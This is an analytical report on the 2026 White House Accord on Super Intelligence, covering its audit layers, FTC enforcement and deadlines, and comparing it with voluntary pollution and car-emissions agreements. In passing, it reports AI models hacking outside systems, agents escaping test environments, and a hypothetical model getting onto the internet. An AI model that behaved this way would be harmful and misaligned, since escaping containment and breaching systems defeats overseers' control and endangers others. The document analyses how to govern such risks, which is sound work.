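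## The 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The six companies that signed President Trump's accord on 29 September 2026 promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. They will hire those outsiders themselves, so a company can replace an auditor it finds too critical.

The full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The document has one page of text and one of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

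### Who signed and who wrote it

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company while Altman gave the keynote at its developer conference.

Executives from several other large firms attended the White House lunch without signing the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and executives from the chipmaker AMD and the data company Palantir. Apple sent nobody, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul text, so they evidently don't object to voluntary commitments as such. Microsoft also signed the Paris Call six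 weeks after the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call.

The first draft came from Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. He was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

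The accord is still a government-brokered agreement, because Trump convened the lunch and announced the result. But Meta seems to have done much of the work that Biden's officials did in 2023. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, saying it went too far, so a text that Zuckerberg drafted probably started close to what the least willing signatory would accept. This may be why the accord has so little detail and why Meta joined.

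### What the text requires

The signatories agreed to what they call four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the wording. In plain words, each company is to:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats.
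2. Give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and to see that any problems are fixed.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the monitoring works.
4. Choose an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal team and the auditor and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model under test gets onto the internet, the monitoring should raise an alert. The internal team then checks whether the alert came in time and closes the gap, and the auditor later tests whether a similar escape would set off an alert. The directors see both reports and can ask why a gap is still open.

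The board committee exists partly because managers can ignore their own staff. As Basu noted, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reports to independent directors is harder to ignore. But the accord does not prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The company must fix the problem, but none of the four layers requires it to hold back the model in the meantime.

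The strictest clause requires a company's controls to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". On a literal reading, a company breaks this promise whenever one of its models hacks a system in a way the company didn't intend, however good its controls were. A company would no doubt reply that it promised only to have controls designed to prevent this.

It is also uncertain how much of the text is a promise. Mondaq and Infosecurity Magazine both describe the layers as things that companies "should" do, which sets a standard without promising to meet it. The firmest commitment comes after the layers, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Without that sentence, a company could have argued that it had only endorsed the layers as good ideas.

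Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". The accord adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but this does not commit anyone to support a particular law.

The accord contains no penalty and names no agency to supervise the companies. It has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how independent auditors must be or what they must test. It also doesn't require companies to publish the results, so if an auditor found that a lab's monitoring had missed half of the simulated break-ins, the lab could keep that finding secret. In this respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised public reports on their major models.

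### Whether official backing strengthened the September promises

Two signatories had made a more demanding promise earlier that month. In his pacing essay, Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This promise and the two companies' existing arrangements are points of comparison for the accord.

| Duty in the accord | What Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised or done | Change for these two labs |
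|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and controls | Published safety frameworks that cover dangerous capabilities | Little, apart from the clause on unintended hacking |
| Internal team | Staff responsible for safety, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Little |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | Weaker |
| Independent board committee | At OpenAI, a board safety committee since 2024; at Anthropic, board approval of changes to its safety policy | Probably more for Anthropic than for OpenAI |
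| Regular meetings | Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | More companies, and a stated purpose |

The difference matters for outside evaluation. If a lab decided in October to let its models run many more of the lab's research experiments, an evaluator with an employee's access could find out that week, ask the staff about it and judge whether safety work was keeping up. An auditor under the accord might arrive months later to check whether the lab's monitoring had operated as designed, and could truthfully report that it had. Unlike the evaluator's work, that audit can't reveal whether the lab is pacing itself, because nobody has asked the auditor to check.

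The accord also doesn't specify how much access an auditor must have. A firm that interviews managers for two weeks each year might count as an independent external auditor, but it would fall short of what Amodei described.

The other four companies, by contrast, have now all promised some kind of outside assessment of their controls. Hassabis and Musk had endorsed the pacing essay without offering to admit evaluators, and Meta and Nvidia had not endorsed it. Official backing thus extended a weaker version of the promise to admit evaluators from two companies to six.

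Whether that trade is good depends on whether Anthropic and OpenAI still keep their earlier promises. Nothing in the accord releases them from those promises, and a single team of evaluators could satisfy both texts. The danger is that people will check only the weaker duty. The accord will have diluted the earlier promise if either company names an auditor who visits twice a year and claims this fulfills its commitment to outside evaluation, but not if the company also installs a resident team.

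### How a voluntary promise can gain legal force

Mondaq's analysis concluded that a company faces no legal consequence for failing to comply with the accord. The accord itself imposes none, but a company that breaks its public promise may violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, because the broken promise can deceive customers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, wrote that the FTC can enforce commitments like those AI developers made at the White House.

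The FTC's test for deception has three parts, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*. There must be a representation, omission or practice by a company; it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably; and it must be material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision, such as whether to buy.

Suppose a lab announces that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls, when the auditor has seen only a slide presentation. The announcement is a representation, and most customers would take it to mean that someone had tested the controls. It is harder to show that the claim is material, because someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot may never have heard of the accord. A bank, however, might well ask about audits before giving a model access to its systems.

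The signatories have made this part of the case easier for the FTC. In the accord, they wrote about developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Zuckerberg posted the next day that the controls and audits should "give people more confidence" in the technology. Given these statements, a company would struggle to argue that its customers don't care whether the audits take place.

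Vague promises would be difficult to enforce, because the FTC would have to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". It would be far easier to prove that a company had not hired an auditor by a set date. A company could reduce its risk by openly withdrawing its promise before that date, since customers would then know the promise no longer applied. Section 5 is better suited to punishing a lab that pretends to keep a promise than one that publicly withdraws it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

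The FTC usually responds with an order. Most companies settle, agreeing to stop the practice and accept supervision, typically for 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can seek large penalties only if the company then violates the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ruled that the agency could not use its main route to the federal courts to recover consumers' money.

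FTC enforcement can be slow, as it was with Facebook, now Meta. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking its privacy promises to users. The resulting order took effect in 2012 without a fine, and in 2019 Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for violating it. The order also required regular outside assessments of Facebook's privacy controls. The accounting firm Facebook hired reported that the controls were working effectively, at a time when Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data. The AI accord also relies on company-paid assessors, but no FTC order requires their assessments.

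Enforcement would depend on the FTC's willingness to act, because customers can't sue under Section 5. Many states have similar laws that their attorneys general can use. The evidence on whether the FTC would act is mixed. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with trouble from AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it thought the order unduly burdened innovation. But according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agency still intended to pursue companies for false statements about what their AI can do. A company's false claim about an audit would be closer to those cases than to Rytr's,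 which concerned what customers might do with a product.

Securities law may offer another route. It prohibits companies from misleading shareholders about matters important to them, and a false claim about a safety audit might violate that rule. This applies most directly to the publicly traded signatories. OpenAI said in September that it would delay its initial public offering.

### The FTC investigation

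The FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, but declined to give details, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the investigation, who said the agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The investigation therefore cannot have been a response to the accord.

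The FTC is examining whether the companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the agency was reportedly focusing on controls over AI agents, the handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. The agency planned to demand documents and compel executives to testify, and its targets included METR, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*.

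Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, as of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found a violation or what it might do about one. Such investigations are normally confidential and can take years, so a lack of news is weak evidence either way.

The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so in its investigation it could obtain audit reports that the accord lets them keep private. That might make the audits more honest, or it might lead a company's lawyers to ask the auditor to write less down.

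It could also make outside evaluators harder to find. METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator, now faces demands from a federal agency because of its work in this field. Evaluators can also cause harm. Meta attributed its own hacking incident to Irregular, an outside company that accidentally gave the model internet access while testing it. An auditor considering a contract in December 2026 has good reason to ask who will be liable if a test goes wrong.

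### The deadlines set on 3 December

At first the accord had no dates and nobody in charge. NPR reported that on the day of the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

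Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC
- Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War
- Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office

Ferguson's membership could help enforcement, because he heads the one agency with an obvious way to punish a broken promise and will know what the companies agreed to. It could also hinder enforcement, because if a company misses a deadline, he would have to choose between bringing a case and protecting the reputation of an agreement he helps run.

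The task force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed dates with them. The White House published the results on one of its social media accounts that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promises remain voluntary, and no deadline had passed as of 6 December.

| Deadline | Duty of each company | Good evidence of compliance | Evidence of failure |
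|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A named head, and a description of the team's powers | No identifiable team, or one with no access to the models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the scope of its work | A statement that talks are continuing, or an auditor with close ties to the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A public document with dates | No announcement |
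| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Published standards, or confirmation by the auditor | An admission or leak that the standards are unfinished |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to get a committee of independent directors together to check that the company is keeping to the accord | A dated statement that the committee met, and who sits on it | No meeting and no serious attempt to arrange one |

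The roadmap will be the easiest duty to judge, because the companies promised to announce it. A company that has published nothing by 1 January will have broken that promise. For the other duties, silence is only weak evidence of a breach, because a company could comply by hiring an auditor on 20 December without telling anyone.

Six companies with five duties each make 30 results to check, 18 in December and 12 in January. A fair count would mark each result as kept, broken or unknown. Counting unknowns as broken would repeat a problem with the scoring of earlier pledges, which took points from companies for saying nothing. Counting them as kept would be worse, because a company could get full marks by doing nothing and staying quiet.

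Some of these duties may change little about what companies do. Crowell & Moring observed that many AI developers already have internal safety teams, so they could meet the first duty by redescribing an existing team. The auditor is more likely to be new, at least for companies that had made no similar promise. But auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if no audit has been done.

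The commitment on board meetings has the weakest wording. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA, the companies "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January. A company that tries to arrange a meeting and fails has arguably kept this promise. Trying is not enough to meet the auditor commitment, because the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor".

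These dates give the FTC something more definite than the September text did, but the White House published them on the companies' behalf. A deception case would be easier if a company had repeated the date to its own customers, so a lab's lawyers may prefer to leave the announcement to the government.

### A first step, a shield or a reason to meet

Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Zuckerberg added that it wasn't meant to be the only thing the industry ever did. The December dates support this view, because the companies went from no deadlines to five dated duties in 65 days. Mondaq's analysis also describes the accord as a possible model for regulation that would require independent audits without prescribing every technical safeguard. Legislators have begun to fill some of the accord's gaps. California has passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors,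 and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation and many of the accord's other principles.

Not everyone who supported the accord wanted a follow-up. Basu contrasted Amodei's remark with the reaction of David Sacks, who treated the accord as if it had achieved its goal. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks.

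People who see the accord as a shield against legislation can cite what happened in the Senate on the day it was signed. Senator Mark Warner asked his colleagues to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate then left Washington, and Warner expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections.

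The close timing doesn't show that the accord stopped the bill. One senator's objection was enough to block the bill, and Cruz could have objected without the accord. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported early that morning, before the lunch, that broader talks on a bipartisan bill had already stalled. Knowing that a voluntary text was coming could have made senators less eager to compromise, but the draft had been circulating for only a few days.

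Events in the House better support the shield theory. Some members had been pressing Johnson, whose conversation with Zuckerberg led to the accord, to keep the House in session and act on AI. After the lunch he told reporters that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, and he called consensus "elusive". Duball called the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed. But Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that same week that Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety, so the accord had not persuaded all Republican leaders that a law was unnecessary.

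A stronger test will come when Congress next votes on a bill with mandatory audits. If opponents argue that the companies are already arranging audits voluntarily, the accord will have helped the companies resist mandatory audits, intentionally or not. It could also serve as a first step toward mandatory audits, even in the same debate, if supporters argue that six companies have shown audits to be practical.

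A third reading is that the accord's value lies in its line about regular meetings. Rivals that were already discussing safety now have a president's endorsement for meeting, though it gives them little protection under antitrust law. Regular meetings could raise each lab's trust in the others, or lower it if a lab concludes that its rivals are stalling.

All six companies met on 3 December, but officials were present and the meeting was mainly to set dates. The standards due on 31 January are "internal", so each company can write its own without consulting the others. If the six adopt much the same standards, particularly if some are burdensome, that would suggest they had used their meetings to agree on something the accord didn't require.

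## Government-backed voluntary agreements in older industries

It may take years to find out whether the September accord changes what the labs do, and there are few comparable labs outside it. Researchers have had better data on older industries. In the 1990s, some American chemical companies joined voluntary pollution programmes and many others did not, but both groups had to report their toxic emissions to the government. Economists could therefore estimate how much difference joining made, which they cannot do from AI companies' compliance scores.

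Three programmes roughly match the kinds of AI agreement. American chemical makers ran Responsible Care by themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the terms of the 33/50 programme and invited companies to join. European car makers negotiated an agreement on carbon dioxide with the European Commission, and the Commission took on duties of its own. Ranking the three would not show the effect of government involvement, because they differ in too many other ways, but each offers evidence about how such promises succeed or fail.

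### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after accidents such as the one that killed thousands at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, for instance, but let each company choose how much and how, so a company might have complied by planning to use less office paper.

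King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. They tested whether members' plants improved on this measure faster than other plants did.

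Members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and in King and Lenox's simpler analysis they also improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. In a separate before-and-after comparison, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, compared with about 2 for members.

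The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members might well have called the programme a success.

King and Lenox thought some companies had joined to shield themselves from scrutiny. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, since it often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

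Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Responsible Care may also have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, as King and Lenox suggested. If every company feared regulation, outsiders also had reason to clean up, and a comparison between the groups would not show this effect. The study is therefore better evidence that joining did not help than that it did harm.

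The industry later tightened the programme. In response to the research, it said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. A weak voluntary programme can apparently improve if outsiders can measure it and embarrass the people who run it.

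King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety body, which had twice given the regulator its assessments. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 high-priority chemicals 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the EPA did not promise leniency to companies that joined or extra scrutiny of those that didn't.

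Total releases fell by much more than both goals required, but this is weak evidence of the programme's effect. The EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, so it also counted cuts that companies had already made. Resources for the Future's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* points out that some of the chemicals were also subject to binding rules under the Montreal Protocol (the treaty that protects the ozone layer) and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act.

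Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, tried to isolate the effect of joining among American chemical companies. They found that companies had strong reasons to join if they wanted public recognition or hoped to avoid legal liability and the cost of future regulation. Because such companies might have cut their releases anyway, they corrected for self-selection, and still found that participants reduced their releases by more than non-participants.

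Later researchers disagreed about this result. Resources for the Future reported that one study left out two chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol and found that participation led to higher emissions. Innes and Sam cite a 2007 paper by Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not the Madhu Khanna of the original study), who argued that the effect disappears once the analysis allows for changes over time. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) again found that participants' releases fell significantly faster, though the effect was weaker with participation data for whole firms.

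Two decades after the programme began, economists were still arguing about whether it had worked, even though they had mandatory data from a large number of plants. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used mandatory data rather than companies' voluntary reports because earlier research on greenhouse gases had found that firms disclosed their reductions strategically, and that the reported cuts might be no more than greenwash.

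### The European car makers' agreement

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The market average in 1995 was 186. Eleven car makers backed the promise, which is annexed to the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998). The Commission agreed to monitor progress jointly with ACEA and report on it annually. It also examined the promise under EU competition rules and saw no problem, according to CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules*. AI labs still worry about whether their own agreements would comply with competition law.

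The threat of legislation behind the agreement was unusually explicit. The European Parliament had called for legal limits in 1997 and opposed a voluntary deal in principle. In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission wrote that it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, unless factors outside the industry's control caused the failure. It would judge progress mainly against a range of 165 to 170 grams in 2003. ACEA assumed that, as long as it kept its promise, the promise was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of fuel consumption or carbon dioxide.

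The car makers missed their target, which was an average across all members. No binding rule divided the work among them, so each could hope that the others would do more. The ICCT, a transport research organisation, found that emissions fell by only 0.6% to 2.2% a year between 1998 and 2006. Getting from 186 grams to 140 in 13 years required an average cut of about 2.2% a year, a pace the industry reached only in its best year.

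Once it was clear that the industry would miss the target, the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits. The EU adopted them in April 2009, with a fleet average of 130 grams (European Parliament, *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, 2009). The limits applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015 (International Energy Agency, *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*). Each manufacturer had its own limit, which solved the problem of dividing the work among them. A manufacturer whose fleet exceeded its limit had to pay a premium for every car registered (Climate Change Laws of the World, *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*).

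Nobody can say precisely what the voluntary agreement added, because Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar commitments, leaving no obvious comparison group. It may have delayed regulation by about ten years. The case for such a delay is stronger here than for the 2023 White House pledges, because the Parliament wanted limits and the Commission had promised to consider a law if the talks failed. But member state governments favoured an agreement, so a law in 1998 was far from certain. The agreement also had a lasting effect on reporting, as the European Commission (2010) was still publishing emissions data for each manufacturers' association to keep its reports comparable with those from the voluntary period.

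### What a typical programme achieves

In a 2007 book, Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, collected case studies of seven programmes, six dealing with companies and one with households in California.

| Programme | Incentive or threat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 33/50, United States | Public recognition and fear of regulation | Estimated effect of up to 28%, later disputed |
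| Energy agreements, Denmark | Near-total rebate of a green tax for energy-intensive firms, repayable if they failed to follow through | Reductions of 2% to 8% |
| Climate change agreements, United Kingdom | Part of a policy mix with an energy tax | Emissions well below target, but only a modest effect beyond business as usual |
| Keidanren plan, Japan | Threat of a tax or an emissions cap | On track for its target, though an economic slowdown hides the effect |
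| Climate Wise, United States | Free technical advice | Little or no effect on fuel use, and no visible effect of any kind after two years |
| Industry declaration, Germany (cement only) | None at first | Efficiency improved no faster than in the previous two decades |

The energy programmes all had effects below 10%, typically near 5%. Morgenstern and Pizer, in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, concluded that voluntary programmes probably reduce pollution by no more than 5% against a credible baseline. Early gains may also fade, because the most cooperative firms join first and take the cheapest steps first. Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) reported similarly disappointing results from Nicole Darnall and a colleague, who pooled nine earlier studies. Darnall blamed weak goals, among other things.

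Strong incentives brought in many more firms but did not make each firm do much more. Wider participation can still be valuable, because a programme that cuts its participants' emissions by 5% cuts the industry's total by 1% if it covers a fifth of those emissions, and by 5% if it covers all of them.

### Why a firm signs when a law is possible

Economists usually explain such agreements by the threat of something worse. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997; published in a journal in 1998) models a firm that signs because refusing might lead to legislation. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that the law will pass.

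Suppose that cutting pollution by q% costs a factory owner q²/100 million dollars. A 10% cut then costs $1 million and a 50% cut costs $25 million, because the owner makes the easiest cuts first. A proposed law would require a 50% cut, and has a 36% chance of passing if the owner refuses to sign an agreement. Refusing therefore costs 0.36 × $25 million, or $9 million, on average. The owner could cut pollution by 30% for $9 million, so the owner will sign an agreement to cut up to 30% and reject one that requires more.

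Trying to pass the law gives the regulator an expected cut of 18% (0.36 × 50%). Both sides therefore prefer any certain cut between 18% and 30% to a fight over legislation. The owner will offer as little as the regulator will accept, and the final cut depends on who bargains better.

| Chance of the law | Owner's expected cost of refusing | Largest cut the owner will accept | Average cut from pursuing the law |
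|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1 million | 10% | 2% |
| 36% | $9 million | 30% | 18% |
| 64% | $16 million | 40% | 32% |
| 100% | $25 million | 50% | 50% |

A firm that acts early can weaken the threat of a law. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, assume that the chance of a law depends on how hard the regulator pushes for it. Suppose the owner first cuts pollution by 10% without an agreement. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and pushes less hard, so the chance of one drops from 36% to 16%. Refusing an agreement now costs the owner $4.84 million on average, including $1 million for the early cut, and the largest total cut the owner will accept drops from 30% to 22%. By the same logic, labs that published their own safety frameworks may have reduced what governments could later ask of them. The model leaves out the opposite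 effect, seen in California, where legislators built on the frameworks.

Firms may also sign an agreement and then not fully comply. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that most such agreements are not legally binding, so the only punishment for a breach is a law passed later. If the owner values a future dollar at 80 cents and the chance of a law after a breach is still 36%, the threat is worth only $7.2 million. The owner would then make a cut of about 27% instead of the agreed 30%. A firm may even sign with no intention of complying, just to postpone the law.

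When an agreement covers several firms, the threat usually applies to the whole industry. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that some firms may then comply while others free-ride, as any of ACEA's members could have tried to do.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. A study summarised in Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* found that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation had a significant effect. But in Morgenstern and Pizer's cases, the difference between strong and weak incentives was small, and the car makers missed their target despite an explicit threat. They may have doubted that a law would come soon, or decided that ten years without one was worth having.

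### What carries over to AI labs

The clearest lesson for AI comes from the European Commission's threat to car makers, which specified the failures that would lead it to propose a law. The 2026 White House accord contains no such warning, so labs have little idea what would happen if they did badly. A government that wanted more from the labs could set a deadline and a test, and name the bill it would support if they failed.

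The accord also resembles Responsible Care in that most of it concerns what a company must have in place rather than what it must achieve. Its clause on unintended hacking is an exception. Unlike Responsible Care, the accord requires outside auditors from the start.

The car agreement suggests that any joint slowdown would need a separate limit for each lab. If several labs promised to limit only their average pace of progress, each would want the others to do the slowing.

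The effects were also small enough that Morgenstern and Pizer found it hard to recommend voluntary programmes where people want major changes in behaviour. Holding back a profitable model would be a major change for an AI lab, unlike publishing a report on safety tests it already runs.

Because there are only a few AI labs, they can watch each other more closely than 1,500 chemical companies could, and each has more to lose if the group's reputation collapses. King and Lenox noted that the nuclear industry's safety body also had few members. But regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear operators, whereas AI labs are racing each other.

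With so few labs, it is also very hard to measure whether an agreement worked. Suppose three labs sign and three don't, and all three signatories are safer than all three outsiders. If signing made no difference and every safety ranking of the six were equally likely, this would still happen one time in 20. An effect of 5%, which researchers struggled to detect among hundreds of factories, would be undetectable among six labs.

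AI also changes too quickly for the methods used in older industries. The 33/50 programme ran for four years before its final deadline and the car makers had ten years, while a lab may replace its best model within months. A five-year study would describe systems that nobody uses any more. Short deadlines like those the White House set in December suit the AI industry better, although they allow time only for simple duties such as hiring an auditor.

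The largest difference is what researchers can count. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent of pounds of emissions weighted by toxicity. Researchers could instead count incidents in which a model hacks an outside system, but a lab that looks harder will find more of them, just as careful reporting may have made Responsible Care's members look dirty. The worst accidents are also too rare to reveal much about a company's normal conduct, since a careless lab could go years without one.

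Mandatory incident reports from all labs, including those that had not signed an agreement, would be the closest equivalent to the chemical data. They would be most useful if they began before the next agreement, so that researchers had a baseline.

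## How to count an agreement as coordination

Researchers don't yet have that kind of baseline for AI, so counting how often the labs have coordinated means judging each agreement by its text and by what the labs did afterwards. Careful people can reach very different totals. By early December 2026, the count is six or seven if it includes every safety text that at least two frontier labs signed, but zero if it requires proof that the labs changed their conduct because of each other.

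### A forecasting question about three labs

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has had to settle a question of this kind. In *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), users forecast whether at least three labs would jointly commit to "constrain their AI's capabilities" before 2026. The question opened in May 2023 and drew 59 forecasters, who put the chance at 0.5% by November 2025. It resolved as No, according to *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, a Metaculus page that reuses the question as a condition for another forecast.

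Manifold, where users bet with play money, ran a copy of the question, titled *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*. It listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs of April 2023. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face could join them by using about ten times more computing power for training. At least three signatories had to be frontier labs on the day of the statement.

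All four original labs signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, well before the deadline. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. If that counts as a commitment to constrain capabilities, the answer should have been Yes.

This reading has some merit. A lab that stops developing a model has constrained its capabilities, and a promise still counts if it applies only in extreme cases. But the Seoul promise limits how much risk a lab may run, and better safeguards can be enough to stay within that limit. Suppose a lab finds that its new model is good at hacking, adds filters that block nearly all requests for help with attacks, and releases it. The lab has kept its promise, although the model underneath the filters is as capable as before. It is also a little unclear whether the labs "issued" a statement that two governments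 announced.

No is therefore the better answer, though the question's title does not rule out Yes. Forecasters seem to have agreed, since a year and a half after Seoul they put the chance of Yes at 0.5%. Fifteen people also forecast that artificial general intelligence would arrive in May 2030 if three labs made the statement, and in April 2028 otherwise. These fifteen may have been imagining a commitment that would actually slow the labs down, but a group this small provides only weak evidence.

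A deadline at the end of 2026 would probably not have changed the answer. None of the texts that labs signed and published that year limits capabilities. Amodei did call for slower improvement in his essay, but the essay was not a joint statement.

### A market that also requires action

Another Manifold market is on whether the AI safety community will achieve "a significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027. A Yes requires at least two of three things: at least three of the top five labs "publicly committing to and implementing significant voluntary slowdowns", an agreement between countries, and substantial regulatory barriers. The slowdown must also be "a material change from the previous development pace".

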